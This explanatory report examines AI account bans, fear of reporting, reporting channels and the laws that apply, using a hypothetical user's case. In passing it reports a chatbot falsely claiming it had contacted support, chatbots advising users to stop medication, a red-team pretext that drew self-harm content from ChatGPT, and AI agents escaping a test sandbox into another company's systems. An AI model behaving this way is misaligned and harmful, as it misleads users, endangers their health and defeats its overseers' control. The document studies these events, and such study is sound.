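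### The mistaken suspensions of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". The service-monitoring site Pingoru keeps a copy of OpenAI's updates under the title *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions just under two hours later. At 16:09 it announced that all affected services had recovered, but it was still finding more affected users that evening. It restored the accounts, emailed their owners, and closed the incident the next morning, nearly 17 hours after it began.

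*OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* notes that OpenAI had not published a detailed explanation or disclosed how many accounts it had wrongly suspended. It also mentions forum users who said automated replies had rejected their appeals almost immediately. If the bug caused those users' bans, the appeals system was upholding bans that OpenAI considered mistakes. OpenAI appears to have restored the accounts together once it found the bug, so a count of successful appeals might not include them.

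A second episode that month is less certain. On 25 June OpenAI confirmed in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) that it had wrongly cancelled some subscriptions, and about ten hours later it reported a full recovery. In the forum thread *Switching subscription plans can lead to account bans*, several users claimed that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts on 25 or 26 June after they changed plans. The dates match, but OpenAI's notice mentions cancelled subscriptions, not bans, so the two problems may have had separate causes.

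### The deactivations of November 2026

On 7 November 2026, users of free and paid ChatGPT accounts, including subscribers paying $200 a month, began complaining of sudden bans. The Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) that OpenAI's support account declined to handle appeals on a public forum, directed users to the usual appeal routes and gave no reason for the bans. By 8 November, OpenAI had not published an announcement about the bans or the number of accounts banned.

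机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) offers several guesses about the reasons for OpenAI's mass account bans, including a crackdown on people who resell access or use ChatGPT's answers to train rival models, and new limits on how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. Many of the complaints the site collected came from people with shared or resold accounts, though some users said they had done nothing of the kind. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) states that software selected the accounts in batches with no individual review, but the article appears to rest on users' reports.

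The complaints therefore don't establish how many bans were wrong, or even whether the bans came from a single operation. Users who break the rules have a motive to deny it, and those who keep their accounts have no reason to post. But the June error shows that OpenAI can suspend innocent users in groups, so a banned user's denial deserves a proper check. 机器之心 also mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI restored with an apology after 11 days.

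### What happens to the conversations

Anthropic's contract lets it delete a user's data once it ends access, but its current practice is more lenient. Banned users can still log in to export their data or delete their accounts without asking anyone. However, Anthropic may restrict what they can see and export, depending on the violation. This is sensible if a conversation contains, for example, instructions for a weapon. But if a classifier mistook the one conversation Nora needs for a violation, she could lose it.

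OpenAI's arrangements are less clear. Its export tool requires users to log in, which banned users generally can't do. The reply in *Account Deactivated* suggested requesting a copy of the data through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, a separate website for data requests. VPNLab found that the help centre doesn't specify whether this works for deactivated accounts.

Users describe mixed or unfinished attempts to recover their records. In *Export chats from deactivated account*, a law student wrote that exam notes had disappeared with the account and that messages to OpenAI's support and privacy staff had not recovered them. The user echoesofthought, who lost years of journals, asked OpenAI to preserve and export the data. OpenAI later rejected the appeal, and the user was still waiting when they wrote the post. These posts don't show how often requests succeed, since someone who gets their data back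 quickly has little reason to ask a forum for help. Asking for preservation immediately still seems wise, because the data may be gone before an appeal ends.

An export made before any trouble starts is safer, but Nora would have had to make hers after the chatbot gave its advice and before she lost access, during the ten days when she was becoming ill.

### Subscriptions and linked accounts

Getting an account back doesn't always restore what the user paid for. After the June error, OpenAI had to repair subscriptions and credits separately from access. VPNLab cites a report that another user, banned around the end of that month, got the account back with an apology but found it on the free plan. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a user claimed to have lost custom versions of ChatGPT built for a business and the money paid for a subscription. In its general description of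 the appeals process, OpenAI promises to reverse the penalty when an appeal succeeds, but doesn't mention refunds or lost work.

A ban can also affect people who didn't cause it. Anthropic may put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. Members can press a button to request a review. The ChatGPT subscriber who denied owning the banned account OpenAI had linked to theirs said OpenAI rejected their appeal about an hour later.

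Providers have good reason to look for such links, because a banned user could otherwise open another account. But families and colleagues share computers and payment cards. If Nora's brother used her laptop to ask his own chatbot whether she could stop her medicine suddenly, the provider might mistake him for a banned user who had come back.

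## Whether fear of losing an account stops people reporting

Fear of a ban probably does keep some people from reporting AI failures, but the evidence is much stronger for researchers than for ordinary users. To show that fear stops people reporting, we would need evidence that they think a report puts their account at risk, and that some who stay silent would have reported if they had felt safe. Wrongful bans don't prove either point, because users may never hear of them, or may hear of them and report anyway.

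### When a report seems worth the risk

Suppose that a person reports a failure only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × V > c + q × L

Here p is the chance that the report helps, V is the value of that help to the person, and c is the effort of reporting. The person thinks reporting raises the chance of a ban by q, and L is how much they would lose if banned.

In the following illustration, help is worth $100, the effort is worth $2, and a ban would cost $500.

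| Chance that the report helps | Perceived chance of a ban | Expected benefit | Effort plus expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $5 | $7 | Stays silent |
| 5% | 0.1% | $5 | $2.50 | Reports |
| 5% | None | $5 | $2 | Reports |
| 10% | 1% | $10 | $7 | Reports |
| 1% | None | $1 | $2 | Stays silent |

With a 5% chance of helping, the person reports only if the perceived risk of a ban is below 0.6%. A provider could lower that risk or raise the chance that a report helps. If the chance of helping doubles to 10% and the perceived risk stays at 1%, the person gains $3 by reporting, the same as if the chance stayed at 5% and the risk disappeared. A provider that acted on twice as many reports, and let users know it, could therefore encourage this person as much as one that promised never to punish a report. When the chance of helping is only 1%, the report isn't worth the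 effort even with no risk of a ban, so such a promise makes no difference.

The loss from a ban differs greatly between people. Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes might value the account at $20, so a 1% risk of losing it would be an expected loss of 20 cents. Nora would lose a chatbot that draws on months of conversations, along with her evidence, though she could reduce the loss by exporting the conversation before reporting it. Fear should therefore matter most for people who have a long history with the service or need it for their work.

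When Nora decides whether to report, the only ban risk that matters is the risk that reporting adds. If the provider's software was going to flag her messages anyway, her report adds little. But it might lead someone to read a transcript that the software had not flagged. She can't know the true risk, and an alarming post about somebody else's ban could easily raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

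People don't make this calculation in dollars. Nora's main reason to report would be to protect other people, since the chatbot's advice has already harmed her. The formula also leaves out the option of complaining elsewhere. If fear of a ban leads her to describe the advice on Reddit under a pseudonym instead, the provider doesn't receive a report, even though she has spoken up.

### What researchers have described

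The fullest account of this kind of fear is from 2024 and concerns researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. They withheld details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what led to those suspensions.

The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, one of its authors and the artist who found Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". The researchers write that suspensions without refunds quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from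 You". The researchers see this as an attempt to deter copyright research. The wording is aimed at people who infringe copyright, but a tester who deliberately gets the system to reproduce a film character might reasonably worry about it.

Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, but he kept returning and published what he found. His case is good evidence that testing can get people suspended, but not that the risk of suspension stops them from reporting. Someone less determined might have given up after the first suspension without anyone hearing about it.

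The paper's evidence of deterrence comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They report that many researchers begin this kind of work only after seeing others do it, and then keep to what those people did. Some findings may reach only a small group of close contacts. Researchers may also choose milder problems, for example by testing text when images would be more revealing. If this is right, fear can delay a finding or limit who hears about it without silencing the researcher completely, and these effects would be difficult to detect by counting reports.

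Much of the research at the time used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and run on their own computers without risking an account ban. OpenAI's models were also popular, even though the company sometimes suspended people. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues note that its enforcement was often lax, and that its models were capable and widely used. Researchers seem to have accepted some risk when the work was valuable enough, as the formula would predict.

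The researchers concede that their sample is imperfect because it leaves out people who decided against doing safety research, including any who were put off by the legal uncertainty. They may therefore understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because they were arguing for new protections and drew on their own circle. They don't report how many people held back, so their account can't be used to estimate how common this is, but it is still useful as a description of how deterrence can work among people who know the rules well.

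Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, also considered AI researchers to be at risk, because policies on disclosing flaws were uncertain and inconsistent. They compared AI with computer security, where papers describing attacks on real systems were once more controversial and are now common. This suggests that some of the fear could fade as people learn what companies will tolerate. But security researchers developed their norms over decades, and specialists can share such knowledge far more easily than chatbot users can.

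### The warnings about hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering but shows users only a summary of its reasoning. Some people who asked about the hidden reasoning soon received warning emails. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that OpenAI accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatened to cut off their access to the model if they did it again.

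Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* names several people who received OpenAI's warning. Marco Figueroa, who worked at Mozilla, had been trying to jailbreak the model and protested that he was "researching for good". Others believed they had triggered the warning just by writing "reasoning trace" or "internal reasoning" in a prompt.

Both articles rely on an earlier Ars Technica report and on posts by recipients, so they aren't independent confirmations. Still, several named people described receiving the email, and there is little reason to doubt that OpenAI sent it. The trigger is less certain because recipients couldn't see how OpenAI's systems had classified their prompts, and those who blamed a single phrase may have overlooked something else they wrote.

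OpenAI hid the model's reasoning because it wanted to monitor that reasoning without first filtering it for users, and because it wanted to keep a competitive advantage. But a user who gets a strange answer will naturally ask how the chatbot arrived at it. Nora might ask for the reasoning behind the advice to stop her medicine. If she got a warning for asking, she could reasonably conclude that looking into a failure was against the rules.

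Neither article describes anyone who lost access, and the emails threatened access to one model, not the whole account. The recipients complained publicly, so the warnings didn't silence them. People who received a warning and stopped asking would be much harder to find. The episode is therefore better evidence that innocent questions may have led to threats than that the threats deterred anyone.

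### The television case

In October 2026 OpenAI banned the security researcher log4j, apparently the researcher mentioned earlier who got their account back after 11 days. Log4j had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to reverse engineer a Samsung television's software. *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (Borja, 2026) covered log4j's claim that the televisions record audio and screenshots for advertising.

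OpenAI gave "cyber abuse" as the reason for the ban. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that the ban came on 23 October, two days after log4j made the work public, and that about $500 in credit was lost. Koebler (2026) also reports the ban in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, and adds that OpenAI warned or restricted other users who said they had asked Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code.

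These reports of the ban trace back to log4j's own posts. The evidence for the reinstatement is a screenshot log4j posted on 3 November of an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email didn't mention reverse engineering, but Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, had publicly described such blocks as "mostly accidental" and wrote that Codex users were allowed to reverse engineer things. Given the email and his statement, the ban was most likely a mistake.

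OpenAI probably banned log4j for the content of the work, not for publishing it. The ban came so soon after the publication that it might suggest retaliation, but log4j had exposed the behaviour of a television, which OpenAI had no obvious motive to hide. The restrictions on other users also suggest that the cause was software that couldn't distinguish people examining their own devices from people planning attacks. Other users might find it hard to tell why the ban happened, and someone who read only that OpenAI had banned a researcher who exposed a privacy problem could easily become more cautious about reporting one.

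Koebler found that some people who do this work were moving to models that run on their own computers. This is closer to evidence of changed behaviour than anything in the hidden-reasoning episode. But users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were also complaining that it refused such tasks, so people may have moved for that reason rather than because they feared a ban. If many of them leave, providers lose some of the customers best able to notice a failure and explain it.

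The Log4j ban also caused an argument online before OpenAI reversed it, and the publicity may have helped. Nora couldn't count on strangers taking up her case, and she probably wouldn't want them discussing her illness.

None of these cases shows a provider banning a consumer for filing a report about an AI failure. Southen's comes closest, but he was a tester, and Midjourney's motive is unknown. The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that such bans don't happen, because retaliation is hard to prove.

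### Other reasons people stay silent

Many ordinary users may never worry about a ban because they don't realise that the system has failed. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users of generative AI recalled a good experience with it, but most could not recall a bad one. Some may have had no bad experience or forgotten it, while others may have believed a bad answer. Nora believed the chatbot's advice and might have gone on blaming her illness for what followed.

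A form can help people put the problem into words. The 45 participants in *WeAudit* (2025) filed 164 reports on AI outputs, and 31 of the participants said the form's structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. Participants were already looking for harmful outputs as part of the study, so people using a chatbot for their own purposes would presumably notice fewer.

Users may also decide that the fault was theirs. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found five main concerns, one of which was that users are blamed for the model's limitations. Someone who thinks they asked the question badly has no reason to report the answer. The discussions also show that people will describe harms in public even if they don't tell the provider. They may fear a ban and feel safer under a pseudonym, or they may post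 on Reddit because somebody will reply there.

People who recognise a failure may not know where to report it. When Longpre, Zhu and colleagues talked to researchers who study AI flaws, many were unaware of the existing reporting options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary users are probably even less aware of them. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on them.

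Users may not report a serious failure through a feedback button even when they can see it. Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with one of the site's AI features and show how they would report it. The participants readily used the thumbs-down icon for an unhelpful answer. Some who were given a more serious problem looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the icon was just a vote. Nora might likewise not think to press a thumbs-down button to report that she had been in hospital.

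Some participants doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. After trying a reporting tool designed for AI features, they said its specific design made them more confident that the company would use what they sent. Several also took a thank-you message as a sign that the company would take them seriously. In the formula, both features raise the perceived chance of helping, and they cost the company very little. But the study was small, several of its authors worked for eBay, and it concerned a shopping site, where an AI mistake is rarely as private or as dangerous as Nora's.

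The effect of embarrassment is harder to judge from these studies, though it seems an obvious obstacle to a report as personal as hers. The people behind the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* described very personal episodes to researchers, and the form for relatives asked whether the person had come to believe that the AI was conscious. So some people will talk about such things when someone outside the company asks, but nobody knows how many others saw the questions and left without answering.

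Anonymous reporting might reduce both embarrassment and fear, but only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues reviewed allow it. Anonymity also protects users better from strangers than from the provider. If Nora sent the provider an anonymous report with her transcript attached, it could probably find the same words in its records and identify her account.

A hypothetical example shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose that 1,000 users meet a failure and 400 recognise it. Half of them know where to report it, and half of those 200 think reporting is worth the effort. If a fifth of the remaining 100 stay silent for fear of a ban, the provider receives 80 reports. Without that fear, it would receive 100. If all 400 knew where to report and the other proportions, including the fifth deterred by fear, stayed the same, it would receive 160.

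For ordinary users, fear of a ban is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than not noticing the failure, not knowing where to report it or expecting a report to achieve nothing. Those problems can affect anyone, while fear mainly affects people with a lot to lose. This ranking is tentative because none of the studies compares the obstacles directly. The 20 reports that people withheld out of fear might be unusually important if many concern conversations about self-harm or illness.

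### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by changing the conditions under which people report and seeing which changes affect reporting. They could give volunteers a chatbot account for a month, with credit that the volunteers keep at the end unless they lose the account. The chatbot would make a harmless but clear mistake, such as giving the wrong opening hours for a museum after being shown the right ones. Volunteers would agree beforehand that the study might mislead them about something trivial, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards.

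A separate coin toss would decide whether each volunteer received each of these changes:

| Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A promise that reporting cannot affect the account | Fear of a ban |
| A promise that a person will reply within a week | Expecting no answer |
| A clearly labelled reporting button beside the chatbot's reply | Not knowing where to report |
| A question asking whether anything in the reply was wrong | Not recognising the failure |
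| An option to report without giving a name | Embarrassment |

Each volunteer would take part in all five comparisons, so the study wouldn't need a separate group for each explanation. If 10% of people reported without a given change and 15% with it, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 1,400 volunteers.

The researchers could also vary the credit, giving half the volunteers $5 and half $100. If fear of a ban keeps people silent, the promise to protect accounts should increase reports more among those with $100 to lose. If it increased reports equally in both groups, people might be responding to a friendlier message instead. Testing this would take more volunteers, roughly 5,600 if the difference in the promise's effect between the groups was also five percentage points.

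The promise might discourage reporting among people who had never thought about bans until they read it. The experiment would therefore measure the promise's overall effect, not how much people had feared bans beforehand. The overall effect is arguably more useful to a provider deciding whether to make the promise. To learn about the fear itself, the researchers could ask everyone who stayed silent to explain why in their own words, before any question mentioned bans.

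A museum's opening hours are unlikely to embarrass anyone, and a month-old account with $100 in it is a poor substitute for the one Nora could lose. A provider could run a more realistic trial by showing the promise to a random half of the real users who open its reporting page, then counting how many in each half finish a report. It would have to keep the promise and agree in advance to publish the result. The trial would still miss people who were too worried to open the page, so the provider would also need to show the promise elsewhere, perhaps beside the chat window.

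The ChatGPT bans of November 2026 allow a rougher test. If news of the bans frightened people out of reporting, the number of reports per active user about harmful answers should have fallen at OpenAI relative to another provider. The comparison would have to leave out complaints about the bans, which presumably rose, and both companies would have to release their counts.

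## Where users can report AI failures, and what happens to the reports

Once Nora is well enough to report the chatbot's advice, she can press a button in the app, write to the provider or contact an outside body. She could use most of these routes even after a ban, but with hardly any of them would the recipient have to reply. The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, though individual companies and databases differ.

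| Route | Who may report | What counts | Account needed | Who sees the report | Answer owed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Users of the service | Any bad answer | Yes | Provider | No | No |
| Provider's form or email | Generally anyone | Content that is illegal or breaks the provider's rules | Usually not | Provider | Mainly for illegal content in the EU | Totals at most |
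| Bug bounty | Good-faith security researchers | Security weaknesses | Usually, for testing | Provider | Depends on the programme | If the provider agrees |
| Incident database | Anyone | AI harms within its scope | No | Editors, then the public | No | Yes, if accepted |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | Any consumer complaint | No | FTC and other law enforcement | No | On request, without names |
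| California's SB 53 portal | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | No | State officials | No | Yearly summary from 2027 |
| Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Anyone | Suspected breaches of the Act | No | National authority | No right to a decision | No duty to publish |

### Buttons and forms

OpenAI has several reporting forms, and the right one depends partly on where the user lives. For EU users, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists a form for illegal content, a telephone number and an AI chat that serves as the official point of contact. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* describes a separate British form under that law, which treats content encouraging suicide or self-harm as harmful to children. Users can also report problems through a flag inside ChatGPT or a general web form.

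The forms work much like those on a social network, where one person reports another's post and the company removes it or penalises the poster. OpenAI says it may respond to content that breaks its rules by restricting or closing accounts, warning users, blocking sharing, removing search results, restricting custom versions of ChatGPT, or removing forum posts. None of these actions changes the model. Nora's conversation was private and involved no other user, so the only account OpenAI could penalise over it is hers. A sensible reviewer would presumably pass her report to the people who train the model, but OpenAI doesn't promise that.

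OpenAI promises to tell people, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action because of their report, but it sets no deadline. For illegal content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to confirm that they received a notice and to tell the sender what they decided. But advice to stop a medicine can be dangerous without being illegal, and the Act doesn't fit private chatbot conversations well. Anthropic, for example, considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be covered by the Act, and its EU report describes a user reporting system only for those aspects.

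The same policy repeats the warning in OpenAI's European terms about "manifestly unfounded" reports. The policy isn't limited to Europe, so an American user who looks up how to report a bad answer will find the warning too.

Some users try to report a problem by telling the chatbot. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, which reproduces complaints sent to the FTC, includes one from a ChatGPT subscriber in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure. In April 2025 the subscriber asked ChatGPT to save some writing about their illness. According to the complaint, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed that it had referred the problem to human support and was contacting the support team every hour, then admitted that it had contacted nobody. Gizmodo couldn't verify the complaint, but a user could easily assume that ChatGPT can pass problems to support, especially as OpenAI's real support service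 also begins with an AI chat.

### A test with 20 reports

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that had posed as vulnerable adolescents to test ChatGPT's answers, later tested what happens when a child reports those answers. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes an account for "Mimi", an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin. The researchers used a VPN to place the account in Ireland and changed only one setting, to opt out of having the conversations used for training.

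On 16 September 2025, researchers held two conversations with ChatGPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation. It produced fictional suicide notes, instructions for very low-calorie diets, and factors that might influence where and when a young person chose to die. The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one through OpenAI's web form, choosing "Violence and self-harm" as the reason each time.

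They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. One reply arrived, on 24 September. It didn't identify which report it was answering, address the harmful content or explain what Mimi could do next.

The test doesn't show that OpenAI ignores 95% of reports. The 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single complaint and meant its one reply to cover them all. Even if they had been a random sample, the true reply rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

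CCDH also concludes that OpenAI "fails to act", which goes further than its evidence. The researchers counted replies, but OpenAI could have reviewed the answers or changed the model without writing to Mimi. A reviewer might also have accepted the presentation as a legitimate purpose. The researchers could have tested whether the reports had any effect by repeating the same prompts a month later, alongside similar prompts they had never reported.

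The test's narrower finding is still troubling. Researchers used an account registered to a 13-year-old to report 20 harmful answers about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and two weeks later they didn't know what OpenAI had made of them. Someone who gets that response will reasonably see less value in reporting again. CCDH doesn't mention any penalty against the account, which is mildly reassuring given that the researchers had coaxed the chatbot into some of the answers.

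Brandstätter (2025) covered the findings in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*, while the European Commission was considering whether to put ChatGPT under the stricter rules for very large search engines. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the test. Its current policy on user reports was last updated in May 2026, but it is unclear whether the policy reflects any change in practice. Repeating the test would take little effort, and having several accounts report on different days would give a much better estimate of the reply rate.

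### Bug bounties and incident databases

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders for finding security weaknesses. In answers published with the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that it permits and encourages good-faith security researchers to test its systems through its bounty programme. The programme could suit someone who found a way to read other people's conversations. But nobody attacked Nora's chatbot and it leaked nothing, so its advice probably wouldn't count as a security bug. The same advice might count if a stranger had caused it by hiding instructions in a web page.

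An incident database fits her case better because it covers harm from AI rather than security. The AI Incident Database, probably the best known, accepts submissions from anyone and publishes those its editors approve. However, it relies mainly on accounts that are already public, such as news articles. Nora has only a screenshot, so she might have to post about her illness online to give the editors something to cite. The editors also can't inspect the provider's logs or make the provider reply.

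People like Nora can also turn to a support group, whose members will answer them but can't investigate a model. Michigan Public (2026) describes one called the Human Line, a group of about 200 people who have been through a mental health crisis linked to chatbots, or whose friends or relatives have. It grew out of a few people talking on Reddit. One founding member, Etienne Brisson, had looked for help after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks.

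### Complaints to the FTC

Americans can also complain to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Gizmodo asked it for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some were about fake ChatGPT sites or subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Others described bad advice, including feeding instructions that made a puppy ill and instructions for cleaning a washing machine that led to burned skin. Gizmodo found the complaints about mental health most striking.

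One report is close to Nora's case. In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication. She was there and wanted someone to stop the harm while it was still happening. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a telephone number for the company, and her report went to an agency that doesn't handle emergencies.

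In a complaint to the FTC, a user in Virginia who believed, after weeks of conversations, that assassins were pursuing them asked for an investigation of the chat logs and immediate contact from a person at OpenAI. Only OpenAI could provide either, and an FTC complaint doesn't oblige it to do so.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later found about 200 complaints about major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database. Many concerned ordinary service problems. A Claude subscriber complained that their access was broken and that support had not answered repeated messages. A bereaved parent wrote that ChatGPT had made an abhorrent joke during a conversation about their child's death. The parent kept screenshots but immediately deleted the app and the conversations, which would have given an investigator a fuller record.

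The two counts may overlap, so they can't be added together. FedScoop couldn't verify the complaints. The FTC removes personal details from complaints before releasing them, which would protect Nora's privacy but also prevents outsiders from contacting complainants to check what happened.

*Responsive Complaints* (2025), a set of documents published by FedScoop, includes a complaint from a paying OpenAI customer who claimed to have lost months of work. Among other things, the customer asked the FTC to look into what seems to be possible retaliation against people who "uncover unethical AI behaviors". Most of the complaint is about privacy and data deletion. As a one-sided allegation, it doesn't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for a report, but it does show that at least one ordinary customer suspected it.

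The FTC doesn't reply to each complaint. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to decide where to direct its investigators and to warn consumers about fraud, but did not say whether it was using them to investigate any AI service. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. There is no public sign that these complaints prompted the order.

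Very few people seem to complain to the FTC about ChatGPT. It had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo published its article, so 93 complaints in a year is about one for every 7.5 million users. That rate is rough because most of those users live outside the United States. By comparison, Rowe and colleagues' model linked more than 5,000 Reddit posts to severe mental health crises and self-harm. The two counts cover different periods and the model made mistakes, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who describe these harms in public rarely report them to the FTC.

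### Complaints under the EU AI Act

If Nora lived in the EU, she could use Article 85 of the AI Act, which lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. She could complain without having an account or showing that she had been harmed, but she would need grounds to believe that someone had broken the Act. That requirement makes her case difficult, because a harmful answer isn't in itself a breach.

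The Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's disability and distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Nora might argue that the chatbot exploited her bipolar disorder, but one piece of bad advice is weak evidence of that. Better evidence, such as how the model usually answers people who mention the illness, would be on the provider's servers.

The authority must take complaints into account when it decides what to investigate, and handles them under its own procedures. Article 85 gives Nora no right to a decision about her own case and doesn't require the authority to publish anything. Her complaint might still help if several people sent similar ones, since a pattern could justify demanding the provider's records. The article has applied only since August 2026, so little is known about how authorities treat complaints about chatbots.

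### California's channel for critical safety incidents

California has a reporting channel specifically for AI. SB 53, its law on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models), took effect on 1 January 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The public may also report these incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal where anyone can do so confidentially.

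According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report includes the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Nora could provide most of this with one screenshot, but she would struggle to explain why the incident qualifies.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident that qualify:

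- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a fourth kind of incident, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt. In this kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

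The law probably wouldn't cover the bad answer a chatbot gave Nora, even if the same advice had put 60 people in hospital instead of affecting one person. The definition reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) covers particular kinds of conduct, such as evading the developer's control or doing something that would be murder, assault or theft if a human did it. A chatbot that answers a question badly hasn't escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere.

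The threshold for reporting under SB 53 is high. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An incident that led to a single hospital stay is therefore very unlikely to meet it.

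Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Hugging Face therefore had the first evidence, but as an outsider it couldn't have known whether the agents had deceived their developer or what the test was designed to provoke. Arnold and Llerena object that, under laws like SB 53, people are expected to know such things before they report, even though the purpose of reporting is to find them out. The objection is even stronger for ordinary users, who know less about the model than Hugging Face did.

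Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and the law doesn't require it to reply to either group. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. This protects people who write about their health, but it also prevents journalists from requesting the reports as Gizmodo and FedScoop did with the FTC's.

Cal OES hasn't published a count of the reports it has received. From 1 January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary need not include Nora's report, even in a total, if an official set it aside without reviewing it. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53 and that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing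 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

A narrow definition makes sense because Cal OES is an emergency agency. If it invited every complaint about a chatbot, a report of stolen model weights could sit unread among thousands about minor errors such as wrong recipes. A California Assembly analysis describes the channel as a way to track severe or high-risk events. Nora could take a consumer complaint to the California Attorney General's office, which accepts complaints from the public about any business.

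The rules may change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. On 18 November 2026, the state released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. The press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), pairs this with emergency shutdowns of dangerous models and cites AI systems that escaped from tests, so the expansion is probably aimed at events like the Hugging Face attack rather than bad medical advice. In the meantime, Cal OES could count the public reports that fall outside the definition and publish the total with its first summary. If many of them resembled Nora's, legislators would have a reason to consider a separate channel for AI failures that harm one person at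 a time.

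## What the law says about penalising a user who reports

No US or EU law appears to forbid outright a provider from banning a customer who reports an AI failure. Some laws come close, but how much they would help Nora depends on where she lives and why she lost her account. US law gives her some protection if she publishes a review. EU law does more to help her get an explanation and a copy of her conversation.

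### Customer reviews in the United States

Some businesses used to have standard terms that penalised customers for criticising them. Ifrah Law, a US law firm, describes how the retailer KlearGear claimed a couple owed it money under such a term and sent the debt to a collection agency, which damaged their credit score. The couple sued and won a six-figure default judgment.

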